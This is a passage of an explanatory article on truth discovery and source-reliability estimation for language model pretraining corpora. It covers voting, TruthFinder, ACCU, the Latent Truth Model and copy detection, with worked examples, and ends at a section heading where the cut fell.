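# Estimating source reliability in pretraining corpora to make language models more truthful

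## The problem: training text that contradicts itself

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus, much of which developers copy from the web. These documents disagree on many matters of fact, and the standard training procedure does not mark which of them are right. Researchers who study source reliability try to estimate how often a given website, author or publisher is correct, and to use that estimate to influence what a model learns.

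A corpus collected from the web can easily contain four different heights for Mount Everest. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) noted that the top Google results for Everest's height included 29,035 feet, 29,002 feet and 29,029 feet. British surveyors in India announced 29,002 feet in 1856, an American expedition obtained 29,035 with a GPS unit in 1999, and Nepal and China officially recognized 29,029 for years. The most frequent figure in the search results was 29,035, but Li and colleagues took 29,029, which they found on Wikipedia, to be the truth. In December 2020, China and Nepal replaced that figure with 29,031.69 feet, as Wilkinson (2020) reported in *Mount Everest is more than two feet taller, China and Nepal announce*.

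Sources disagree about more than remote mountains. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) examined two domains in which web data was expected to be fairly clean, but found a surprising number of inconsistencies and poor sources.

### What pretraining rewards

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from the corpus to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Post-training then adjusts the result, often with the help of human ratings. Contradictions between documents enter in the first stage. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the usual objective, which for one document is to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

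loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The penalty grows as P falls and does not depend on whether the text is true. Training averages this penalty over the whole corpus.

Suppose ten pages contain the same sentence about Everest's height in feet, but five give the figure as 29,035, three as 29,029 and two as 29,002. If each number is a single token, a model's average penalty on that token is lowest, at 1.03 in natural logarithms, when it assigns the three figures probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A model that assigns 91 percent to the current figure, 29,032, and 3 percent to each of the old ones has an average penalty of 3.51. Training would push this model away from the right answer, because none of the ten pages contains it.

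*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as density estimation, which means fitting the model's probability distribution to that of the text. If the corpus repeats one fact far more often than another, or an error more often than its correction, a model that fits the corpus well will reproduce the imbalance.

Unlike in this simplified example, a real model's prediction depends on everything earlier in the document, so the probability it assigns to each height for Everest changes with context. After three paragraphs in the style of a Victorian geography book, 29,002 becomes more likely, and after a mention of the 2020 survey, the newer figure does. A model can therefore fit the text closely without being right about the facts, but it needs some sensitivity to who is writing and when.

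### Sources, claims and reliability

Database researchers had terms for conflicting data before anyone applied them to language models. The definitions below largely follow *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google paper on scoring websites.

A *data item* is a question of fact with one correct value, such as "Mount Everest, height". A *claim* is the value that a source gives for a data item. The *source* is whatever the claim is attributed to. Dong and colleagues use the word for both single pages and whole websites, but a source can also be an author or publisher. *Source reliability* is the probability that a claim made by the source is correct, so a site with a reliability of 0.9 is right in nine claims out of ten. Reliability doesn't depend on how many facts a site contains, so a site with very few facts can still be highly reliable if those facts are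 correct.

Two claims conflict when they give different values for the same data item. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses close to the smallest possible conflict, a pair of biographies of the same person that differ in only one attribute, such as the university.

The assumption that each question has one correct value does not always fit. A person can have several children, for example, but Dong and colleagues still assume a single value for simplicity, saying that it works well enough in practice. The height of Everest is a subtler case. A Chinese survey in 2005 arrived at about 29,017 feet, but for the rock beneath the snow, so part of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring slightly different things. The 1856 figure was also a careful result for its time, yet a reliability estimate that ignores dates will be lower for every old book that repeats it.

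### Truthfulness, honesty and two kinds of falsehood

In everyday speech a truthful person and an honest one are much the same. For language models the two come apart, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them with three conditions, each of which must hold for every statement S:

- truthful: if the system states S, then S is true
- honest: if the system states S, then it believes S
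- undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone is not enough. A model that learned from its corpus that Mount Everest is 29,035 feet tall, and says so when asked, is honest but wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. Source reliability bears on accuracy, since it concerns what a model learns to represent as true.

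People disagree about whether the word "belief" applies to a computer program. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat a system's beliefs as its internal model of the world, so an honest answer is the value to which that model gives the highest probability. Evans and colleagues prefer standards for truthfulness instead, partly because one can check a statement against the world without settling what the system believes. They also see a loophole in rewarding honesty alone, since a system that is rewarded for false statements and penalized for dishonesty can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehoods.

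A system that states nothing automatically meets the first two conditions, whatever it believes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of test questions about common misconceptions, counts "No comment" as a truthful answer and therefore scores informativeness separately. It otherwise requires statements to be literally true of the real world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as an astrological character reading, counts as false.

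False answers also have different origins. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123. The correct answer is 152,643. The model had not learned multiplication well enough, and its wrong answer need not have appeared anywhere in the training text. Lin and colleagues contrast this with an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that the training objective favors because it has high probability in the training text. Further training on the same corpus should make multiplication errors rarer, but it should also fit the model more closely to the text and so reproduce imitative falsehoods more exactly.

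Kalai and colleagues prove that pretrained models invent falsehoods even when the corpus contains no errors. They focus on arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They treat errors copied from the corpus as a separate factor, which they call "garbage in, garbage out", and add that post-training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

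Estimating source reliability can help only with falsehoods that a model learned from its training text. It can't help with a birthday that appears there only once, because there is no conflicting claim to compare it with, and it can't teach a model to multiply. Other kinds of error may make up much of the problem, but how much is uncertain. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made up the answer than to have learned a false belief.

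### Why counting votes fails

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic view that a model trained on conflicting claims tends to generate the most frequent one, whether or not it is true.

Voting is a reasonable method because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones (364 wrong birthdays for every correct one), so independent errors seldom agree. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) applies this to a model that merely reproduces frequencies. If half the documents give the right answer and the other half divide evenly among N different errors, the model assigns probability 0.5 to the right answer and 0.5/N to each error. With two or more errors, the right answer is the most probable, so the model appears to prefer truth even though it is only reproducing frequencies.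 If all the wrong documents share a single error, the two answers tie.

A vote's first weakness is that it treats all sources as equally reliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three independent sources, one with a reliability of 0.95 and two with 0.6. A majority vote is right about 82 percent of the time, while the best source alone is right 95 percent of the time. Li and colleagues give an example with the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of their three sources list Kenya for Barack Obama and one lists Hawaii, so Kenya wins the vote. But the source that lists Hawaii is also right about the other five politicians, while one of the other two places Abraham Lincoln's birth in Illinois and John Kennedy's in Texas. *Truth discovery*, the family of methods that Li and colleagues survey, uses a source's record on other questions to judge how far to trust it on this one. These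 methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the correct values together, from the conflicting claims alone.

A website's popularity is a poor guide to its reliability. Dong and colleagues point out that most gossip websites have a high PageRank, Google's score for how many pages link to a page and how prominent those pages are, though few people would consider these sites reliable.

The other weakness, shared errors, is harder to repair. Suppose that in the three-source example one of the two weaker sources copies the other. The pair then decides every vote, and the vote is right only 60 percent of the time. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example with five sources in which only the first is right throughout and the fourth and fifth copy the third, so those last three votes amount to little more than one. Sources can also share an error without copying. Many people who have never read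 one another will write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Weighting sources by reliability does not automatically help in such cases, because a method that estimates reliability from agreement can count a shared error as confirmation.

### Where reliability could enter a model

An estimate of reliability can act on a language model in three places, all of which Evans and colleagues anticipated in outline.

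The earliest point at which developers can use reliability estimates is before training. They score each source, based on its claims or other evidence, and use the score to decide how much each document counts. Evans and colleagues suggest giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts and less to unreliable material. In training, each document's loss is multiplied by its weight. If the three Everest pages with 29,029 each counted three times, the best-fitting share for that figure would rise from 30 to 56 percent and overtake the share for 29,035. The share for 29,032 would remain zero, because reweighting only moves probability among claims that the corpus contains.

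Another option is to put a label in front of each training document, such as its web address or a rating of its truthfulness. The model learns what kind of text follows each label, and a user can later request the kind that follows a label associated with reliable text. No documents have to be discarded, so the model can still learn grammar, style and correct facts from unreliable pages, while the label gives it a way to keep their errors separate. This works only if the label correlates with reliability and the model uses it when answering questions.

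Finally, the model may learn to distinguish reliable from unreliable text without being given scores or labels. The training objective encourages this to some extent, because a page that has already got two dates wrong is more likely to get a third wrong, so a model that infers the type of writer from the opening paragraphs will predict the rest better. Building on this, Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that truthful writers on different subjects share recognizable features, such as a formal style and agreement with certain facts, and that a model groups them into one "truthful persona", which it can then apply to new topics. However, no one has checked what the model has grouped together, and it might be grouping writers by formal style rather than truthfulness.

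All three routes leave open whether a model learns a *truth signal*, a pattern in its internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, or only a better estimate of what respected sources say. The two coincide on most data items, so it is hard to tell from the model's answers which one it has learned.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about training by feedback. Suppose an evaluator grades a system's answers without error during training but would make mistakes in other circumstances. A training method that depends only on behavior, and does not favor one system over another that performs equally well, may then produce a system that reports what the evaluator would call true instead of what the system represents as true. The theorem does not cover pretraining on weighted or labeled text, but much the same ambiguity seems to arise there, since a model could learn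 to report what reputable publishers would call true.

The two possibilities lead to different answers when reputable sources are wrong or silent and other evidence points to the answer. Neptune is a good example, which Friedl and colleagues use for a related purpose. Astronomers worked out the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle first observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A perfect estimate of what the reference works of 1840 contained would have left Neptune out, even though the irregularities were already known. Everest's height before 2020 would not work as a test, because no amount of reading could have revealed the result of a survey that nobody had yet made.

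## Estimating reliability and facts together

The principle behind truth discovery, as Li and colleagues state it, is that a source is rated highly reliable if it often gives true values, and a value is probably true if reliable sources give it. This is circular, because scoring the sources requires the correct values, which can't be found without the scores.

The usual solution is to guess either the sources' reliability or the facts, then improve each estimate in turn. A typical program gives every source the same starting reliability, say 0.8, and then repeats two steps. It picks the best-supported value for each data item, weighting each source by its current reliability, and then rescores each source by how well its claims match those values. It stops when the scores or the chosen values hardly change between rounds.

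A made-up example with five sources and ten data items shows how the loop works. Sources A and B agree with each other on all ten items. C, D and E are each wrong on four of the first nine, though never all three on the same item, and on the tenth all three give the same value, which differs from A and B's. A plain vote picks A and B's value on the first nine items and, by three to two, the value from C, D and E on the tenth. Measured against those results, A and B are each right on nine of the ten items, so their reliability is 0.9. C, D and E are each right on five of the first nine items and on the tenth, so their reliability is 0.6.

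If each vote counts in proportion to its source's reliability, the tenth item is an exact tie, 1.8 to 1.8. Whether to change its accepted answer therefore depends on how much more a source with reliability 0.9 should count than one with 0.6, and the methods differ on this.

### Iterative scoring rules

*Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007) posed the problem for websites, under the name "Veracity". The method that came out of this work, TruthFinder, has a basic version that Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, write as two formulas:

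belief in a value = 1 − ∏ (1 − T(s)), over the sources s that give the value

T(s) = average belief in the values that s gives

T(s) is the trustworthiness of source s. If the sources are independent, the first formula gives the probability that at least one of them is right. For the tenth item, it gives 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 for A and B's value and 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 for the rival value. A and B's value scores higher, but the two numbers can't both be probabilities, because at most one of the values can be right and the numbers add up to almost 2. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) attributes the overconfidence to the formula leaving out every source that gives a different value.

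The full TruthFinder reduces the overconfidence with a damping factor and also lets a value gain support from similar values. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) gives the example of a book for which one source lists two authors and another lists the same two and a third. The shorter list supports the longer one, but not the other way round.

Pasternack and Roth's own method, Investment, treats trust as money. Each source divides its trustworthiness evenly among its claims. The belief in a value is the total that its sources invested in it, raised to the power 1.2, and the sources then share that belief in proportion to what they put in:

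belief in v = (Σ T(s) / number of claims by s)^1.2

new T(s) = Σ belief in v × (share of the investment in v that came from s)

Because of the exponent, a source gets a larger return when other sources invest in the same value. Three sources that each invest 0.1 in one value get back about 0.079 each, while a source that invests 0.1 alone gets back 0.063. In the five-source case, the tenth item again starts as a tie because both sides invest the same amount. But A and B hold well-supported claims on the other nine items, so after one round of returns their trust scores are about 0.7, compared with about 0.4 for the other side, which breaks the tie in their favor.

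These rules are easy to follow, but their scores have no fixed meaning, and small design choices change which sources score well. Pasternack and Roth point out that a plain average gives the same score to a source with 90 of 100 claims right and a source with 9 of 10 right, though the first deserves more trust. A sum, however, can give a high score to a source that is right only 10 percent of the time, if it makes very many claims. As a compromise, they propose multiplying the average by the logarithm of the number of claims. This choice matters on the web, where one site may state a million facts and another three.

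### Minimizing weighted disagreement

A second family of methods looks for the values and weights that make the sources' total disagreement with the chosen values as small as possible. Li and colleagues give the general form:

minimize Σ w(s) × d(claim of s, chosen value), over all sources and items

The distance d can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, which suits facts such as birthplaces. For numbers it can be the squared difference, so that a source two feet off on the height of Everest is penalized much less than one thirty feet off. A source whose claims are far from the chosen values gets a low weight, and the chosen values move toward the claims of sources with high weights.

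As written, the formula has a useless solution, which is to set every weight to zero. It needs a constraint on the weights. One possibility is to require that the sum of e^(−w(s)) equals 1, in which case the best weight for a source works out as

w(s) = ln (total loss of all sources / loss of s)

In the five-source case, A and B have each lost 1 point and C, D and E have each lost 4, for a total of 14. A and B therefore get a weight of 2.64 each and the others 1.25 each, so A and B outweigh the other three on the tenth item by 5.3 to 3.8. The next round fails because A and B now agree with every chosen value, which makes their loss zero and their weight infinite. Adding a small constant to each loss keeps the weights finite, but the underlying problem is that the program treats a narrow win on the tenth item as a certainty.

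### Probabilistic models

Probabilistic methods keep track of that uncertainty. They model how sources would produce claims given the correct values and the sources' reliabilities, then infer both from the observed claims.

The oldest of them comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in compiling a patient's record when nobody has the true answer. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates. An entry e[k, c] is the probability that the observer answers k when the truth is c. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation of a program for combining the answers of online workers, describes the two alternating steps. With p(c) for how common answer c is overall, they amount to:

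- Expectation: P(truth is c) is proportional to p(c) × ∏ e[answer given, c], over the observers of that case.
- Maximization: e[k, c] becomes the share of an observer's cases with truth c on which the observer answered k, counting each case by its current P(truth is c).

A full table of each observer's error rates can represent a doctor who regularly calls moderate cases severe, which a single reliability score cannot. But the table requires a fixed set of answers that recurs from case to case, which birthplaces don't have. It also requires many estimates, since even four possible answers mean twelve rates for each observer.

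ACCU, the model in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, replaces the table with one number, the reliability A. It assumes that each data item has one correct value and n possible wrong ones. A source gives the correct value with probability A and any particular wrong value with probability (1 − A)/n. If the sources are independent, and a certain value v is the correct one, the probability of seeing exactly the claims that were made is

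∏ A(s), over the sources that give v × ∏ (1 − A(s))/n, over all the others

To compare candidate values, divide this expression by ∏ (1 − A(s))/n taken over all the sources, a quantity that is the same for every candidate. The factors for sources that did not give v cancel. Each source that did give v leaves a factor of nA/(1 − A). If all values are equally likely beforehand, the probability of v is proportional to the product of these factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

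support for v = Σ ln [ nA(s) / (1 − A(s)) ], over the sources that give v

Each source's vote therefore has the weight ln(nA/(1 − A)). With n = 10, the weight is 2.7 for a reliability of 0.6, 4.5 for 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.99. It falls to zero at A = 1/(n + 1), where the source does no better than picking a value at random, and is negative below that. The probability of v is e raised to the support for v, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all n + 1 values, including those that no source gives, which have a support of zero.

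On the tenth item, A and B now have a combined weight of 9.0, and C, D and E have a combined weight of 8.1. The minority's value therefore gets the higher probability, about 71 percent, and the rival value gets 29 percent.

For the next round, Dong and colleagues define a source's reliability as the average probability that its values are true, which avoids the infinite weights that a simple count would produce here. The first nine items are almost certain, so A and B get (9 + 0.71)/10, or about 0.97, and the other three get (5 + 0.29)/10, or about 0.53. The weights become 5.8 and 2.4. A and B now lead by 11.6 to 7.3, and the probability that their value is true rises to about 99 percent. Further rounds gradually push the reliabilities toward 1 and 0.5. A reliability of 1 is still too high for a source judged on only ten items.

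The outcome depends heavily on n, which the user usually has to choose. A larger n means more ways to be wrong, so three sources are less likely to agree on the same wrong value by chance, and their agreement counts for more. Changing only n, and leaving the claims the same, can change which sources win the tenth item. With n = 100, C, D and E lead at first, by 15.0 to 13.6, but their lead shrinks each round, and A and B win the item in the fourth. With n = 1,000, C, D and E keep the item in every round.

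ACCU also assumes that all wrong values are equally popular. Dong and colleagues offer a variant without this assumption, and a later method, POPACCU, estimates the popularity of each wrong value from the claims, which matters most when most errors give the same wrong answer. Whether sources are independent matters just as much. If B copied A, the two should get one vote of 4.5 instead of two, and the tenth item would keep the value given by C, D and E. The full ACCU model therefore also estimates which sources copy from others.

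### Sources that omit and sources that invent

ACCU allows only one correct value, but a film's cast has several, so a source can leave out a true value or add a false one. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with three sources on a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. A third site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp. Grint and Depp are each listed by one source, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp. A single reliability score doesn't help much either. If leaving out a name counts as denying it, Netflix and BadSource.com are each right on two of the four names, even though Netflix listed nobody who wasn't in the film.

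Their Latent Truth Model gives each source two scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the source lists a value that is true, and specificity is the probability that it omits a value that is false. Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.9 for IMDB, 0.35 and 0.95 for Netflix, and 0.65 and 0.3 for BadSource.com. Suppose also that, before checking the sources, Grint is as likely to have been in the film as not. IMDB lists him, which raises the odds that he was in it to 9 to 1. Netflix omits him, but it often omits people who were in a film, so this multiplies the odds by only 0.65/0.95. BadSource.com also omits him, which multiplies them by 0.35/0.3. The resulting probability that Grint was in the film is 88 percent. The same calculation for Depp gives 7 percent.

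The two scores are unknown in practice, so the program starts by labeling every candidate value true or false at random. It then goes through the values repeatedly, drawing a new label for each based on how its sources performed on all the others, and averages the labels over many passes. A user can also enter earlier beliefs about a source as imaginary past claims. For example, a prior of 90 correct omissions and 10 false listings gives the source an initial expected specificity of 0.9, which takes a fair number of real claims to change.

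### When the claims do not determine the answer

The birthplaces of six politicians, with which Li and colleagues show truth discovery overruling a majority, make a good test of what the claims can establish by themselves. These are the claims:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
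| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Li and colleagues list the result of truth discovery as everything in Source 2's column, including Virginia for Washington and Hawaii for Obama. A check that is not in the survey shows that the claims alone cannot produce this result. If we swap Source 2 with Source 3, and Washington with Obama, the pattern of agreement stays the same. Source 1 still agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, Sources 2 and 3 still agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt, and all three still differ on Gandhi.

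A method that uses only this pattern and treats all sources and all items alike must also treat Virginia and Kenya alike. It can return both of them, or Maryland and Hawaii, but not Virginia and Hawaii. In ACCU, for instance, Sources 2 and 3 end up with equal weights, so Source 1 determines both answers, which are Virginia and Kenya as long as its weight is positive. Porbandar and Mumbai stay tied. A program with a random start could reach the right combination, Virginia and Hawaii, but it would be just as likely to reach Maryland and Kenya.

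One piece of outside knowledge can break the symmetry. Suppose the user knows that Gandhi was born in Porbandar and fixes that value. ACCU without copy detection, with n = 10 and starting reliabilities of 0.8, then returns Kenya for two rounds while Source 2's reliability rises and Source 3's falls. It returns Hawaii from the third round on, and its answer of Virginia stays the same throughout.

Pasternack and Roth built a general way to add such knowledge. The user states facts ("Los Angeles is more populous than Wichita") or rules of thumb ("cities usually grow"), and the program adjusts its beliefs as little as possible to satisfy them. It can make these corrections after every round or only once, at the end. Correcting after every round did better on a task about American and British spelling. The right answer there depends on which spelling the user wants, and the corrections let the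 program learn which sources use it. Correcting only at the end did better when the knowledge was partly wrong, as with the rule that cities grow, because the error could not distort the reliability estimates.

A language model could supply this kind of knowledge instead of a user, because it can estimate whether Hawaii or Kenya is the more plausible birthplace without a hand-written rule. But if the model was trained on the same corpus whose sources are being scored, its estimates are not independent of those sources. An error that is common in the corpus would affect the result twice, through the sources that repeat it and through the model.

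### Why true and false can trade places

The symmetry in the birthplaces table is partly due to having only six items, and more data would probably break it. Yes-or-no questions have another symmetry that no amount of data removes. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it, and for these questions source reliability is identifiable only up to a reversal of true and false.

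Three sources are enough to show this. Suppose they answer independently and are equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. Write d = 2A − 1 for a source's margin over guessing, so that d is 0.8 for a reliability of 0.9. The rate at which two sources agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, then equals the product of their margins. Observing all three pairs gives the products d₁d₂, d₁d₃ and d₂d₃, and therefore

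d₁² = (d₁d₂ × d₁d₃) / (d₂d₃)

Pairs of sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of questions. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁² is 0.64. Computing this doesn't require knowing any correct answers. But d₁ can be 0.8 or −0.8. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with every correct answer reversed, would produce the same agreements, and only the assumption that the sources are mostly better than chance rules this out.

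The formula depends just as much on the sources being independent. If one source has a reliability of 0.7, a second copies it perfectly, and a third has a reliability of 0.9, the formula assigns a reliability of 1 to the first two and only 0.66 to the more reliable third source.

Designers of truth discovery programs have encountered this reversal in practice. Zhao and colleagues warn that their model can reverse every true-or-false judgment and still fit the claims well, and they prevent this with a strong prior that sources seldom add false values. Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery*, found the same problem in a small neural network with one input for each source and a single hidden unit. The network is trained only to reproduce which sources affirm or deny each statement, so the hidden unit that comes to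 represent whether a statement is true could equally well represent whether it is false. Broelemann and colleagues start the training from the assumption that most sources are good, and their results were random without a suitable starting point.

A reversal is much less plausible when a question has many possible wrong answers, because most of the sources would have to choose the same wrong one independently. ACCU can therefore work with sources that are usually wrong. Dong and colleagues require only that a source be more likely to give the correct value than any particular wrong one, which means a reliability above 1/11 when n = 10. This advantage is lost if the wrong answers are concentrated on one value, because the question then effectively has only two possible answers.

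### How much the methods improve on voting

Waguih and Berti-Équille programmed twelve truth discovery algorithms, including TruthFinder, ACCU and the Latent Truth Model, and compared them with majority voting. Much of the comparison used 9,120 artificial data sets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 data items. Because these data sets were artificial, the experimenters knew every correct answer and could decide how often each source was right.

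Precision is the share of values labeled true that really are true. When most sources were reliable, nearly all the methods had a precision close to 1, which left little room for improvement. In the worst scenarios, 80 percent of the sources always gave false values and 20 percent always gave true ones. When each item had only a few different values, most methods had a precision between 0.1 and 0.4. This is worse than random guessing, as one would expect if they had mistaken the unreliable sources for the reliable ones. Precision improved when items had more different values and the false claims were more spread out. In a third scenario, the sources ranged gradually from always wrong to always right, and every method had a precision near zero. Waguih and Berti-Équille call this bad news because real websites may well vary this way.

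They also used five real data sets. The table gives the precision of voting and of whichever method did best on each.

| Data set | Sources | Voting | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books, from booksellers | 877 | 0.980 | 1.000 (MLE) |
| Flight times and gates | 38 | 0.821 | 0.911 (ACCU) |
| Weather | 16 | 0.631 | 0.644 (TruthFinder) |
| City populations, from Wikipedia edits | 4,264 | 0.821 | 0.854 (ACCU without copy detection) |
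| Biographies | 771,132 | 0.707 | 0.709 (2-Estimates) |

The average gain over voting is 0.032, and even this overstates the methods' benefit, because a different method is best on each dataset and a user without the answers would not know which to pick. ACCU gained 9 points on the flight data but lost 11 on the weather data, where its precision was 0.523. The perfect score on the book data also means little, because MLE, a method for yes-or-no claims, had a specificity of zero there and so rejected no false values.

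Studies differ in their results partly because they use different settings and prepare the data differently. Zhao and colleagues reported a precision of 1.000 for a version of the Latent Truth Model on bookseller data. Waguih and Berti-Équille, who prepared their bookseller data differently, measured 0.855, the lowest of all the methods they tested. They also chose a very weak prior that sources list 90 percent of false values, whereas Zhao and colleagues recommend a strong prior that sources list few of them.

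The answer keys are another weak point. For the biographies, Waguih and Berti-Équille had 2,626 checked values, less than 0.1% of the total. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), another comparison of twelve methods, used artificial data to test such small keys and found that they bias the evaluation. Differences of one or two points between methods may therefore not be real.

Of the five data sets, the biographies probably most resemble a training corpus. They contain nearly 11 million claims, but the average source makes only 14 of them and the average data item has 1.05 different values, so most items have no conflict and most sources make too few claims to judge their reliability. The best method improved on voting by a fifth of a percentage point. The methods that check for copying could not finish within the time and memory limits, because they compare every pair of sources, and 771,132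 sources form about 300 billion pairs.

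## Sources that copy one another

ACCU's formula is correct only if the sources err independently. With ten possible wrong values, a source with a reliability of 0.9 contributes a factor of 90 in favor of its value. Three such sources contribute a factor of 729,000, but if two of them copied the third, the factor should still be 90. Two independent sources with the correct value contribute a factor of 8,100, which should outweigh an error and its two copies, but ACCU counts the copies as independent and chooses the error.

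In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong and colleagues assume that a program has access only to what each source currently lists, not to where the source got it. The program therefore has to infer which sources copy from which others, and which claims each copier provides independently.

### Detecting copying from shared mistakes

Good sources often agree on the right answer without copying, but they seldom agree on a wrong one. Suppose two sources each have a reliability A of 0.8, and each data item has n = 10 possible wrong values. If one source copies from the other, it copies each value with probability c = 0.8 and otherwise finds it independently.

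| Outcome for one data item | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct value | A² = 0.64 | cA + (1 − c)A² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong value | (1 − A)²/n = 0.004 | c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

If two independent sources each have a 2 percent chance of giving any particular wrong value, the chance that both give that value is 0.04 percent. With ten possible wrong values, the chance that they agree on one of them is 0.4 percent. If one source copies the other, they agree on a wrong value whenever the first makes a mistake and the second repeats it.

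The odds that one source copied another are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio for each data item. If the prior probability is 20 percent and the two sources agree on ten items, the probability of copying rises to 61 percent when all ten shared values are correct, and to over 99.9 percent when two of them are wrong. One shared mistake is about as strong evidence of copying as twenty shared correct values. But the ratio of 40 for a shared mistake depends on there being many equally likely wrong values. With only one plausible wrong value, the ratio falls to 4.2, so a program that uses the ratio for ten can mistake a popular misconception for copying.

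Unlike these ratios, a difference in reliability can show which source copied the other. If one source is right 60 percent of the time overall, the other is right 85 percent of the time, and the values they share are right 60 percent of the time, the more reliable one is probably the copier.

### Discounting copied votes

A copier may have checked some values or added its own, so Dong and colleagues do not discard all its claims. Their program goes through the sources that give a value one at a time and multiplies each vote by the estimated probability that the source found the value independently of those already counted:

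I(s) = ∏ (1 − c × P(s and t are dependent)), over the sources t already counted

When c is 0.8 and each pair of sources has a 0.4 probability of dependence, three sources that give the same value get votes of 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total. An exact calculation over every possible pattern of copying gives 2.08, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of sources. If dependence is certain, the three votes total 1.24. ACCU multiplies each source's reliability weight by I(s).

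Identifying a shared mistake requires knowing the truth, so the program estimates copying in the same loop as the facts and the reliabilities. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources on the employers of five database researchers. The fourth and fifth sources copy the third, and a plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. In the first round, the program also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sources, because they agree on three researchers. As its estimates of the facts improve, it identifies all the values they share as correct, and the probability drops to 0.18. Copy detection alone gets four employers right. With reliability weights added, the program gets all five right from the fourth round on. Its final reliabilities are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true shares of correct values, which are 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

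Another test of the method used book listings from 877 online bookstores, with the covers of 100 books as the answer key. Voting gave the correct author list for 71 percent of the books. Reliability weights alone raised this to 79 percent, copy detection alone to 83 percent, and the two together to 87 percent. The ten stores that others seemed to copy most were not especially good, and a vote among just those ten was right for only 58 percent of the books.

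Reliability weights can do harm if a program ignores copying. In simulations where 80 percent of the sources were copiers, the weights did worse than plain voting, because a source with many copies appears to have a lot of confirmation. Partial copying is also hard to detect. Another simulation measured how large a group of sources had to be to establish one false value against 25 other sources. The group needed about 500 members if they copied 80 percent of their remaining values from a single source, but only six if they copied half and chose the rest at random.

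### When the copiers are the majority

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) describes a case where looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying. If the copiers already outvote the other sources, the program accepts their errors as true, finds no shared mistakes among them and leaves their votes at full weight. Berti-Equille instead groups sources by known origin, or by how often they agree regardless of who is right, and gives each group about one vote.

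The sources in this case were 13 AI agents, meaning language models with particular prompts or tools, built on only five underlying models. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the method was right 71.6 percent of the time and majority voting 62.4 percent. The gain was smaller on 10,000 questions, where the method scored 70.7 percent and majority voting 67.4 percent.

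The method worked here because the largest group, six agents built on the same model, was also the least accurate. Across 2,852 other selections of agents, discounting helped when the largest group was less accurate than the rest and hurt when it was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell these cases apart without known answers. With 20 known answers, picking the single best agent beat every method of combining agents on three of the four benchmarks.

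### Correlation without copying

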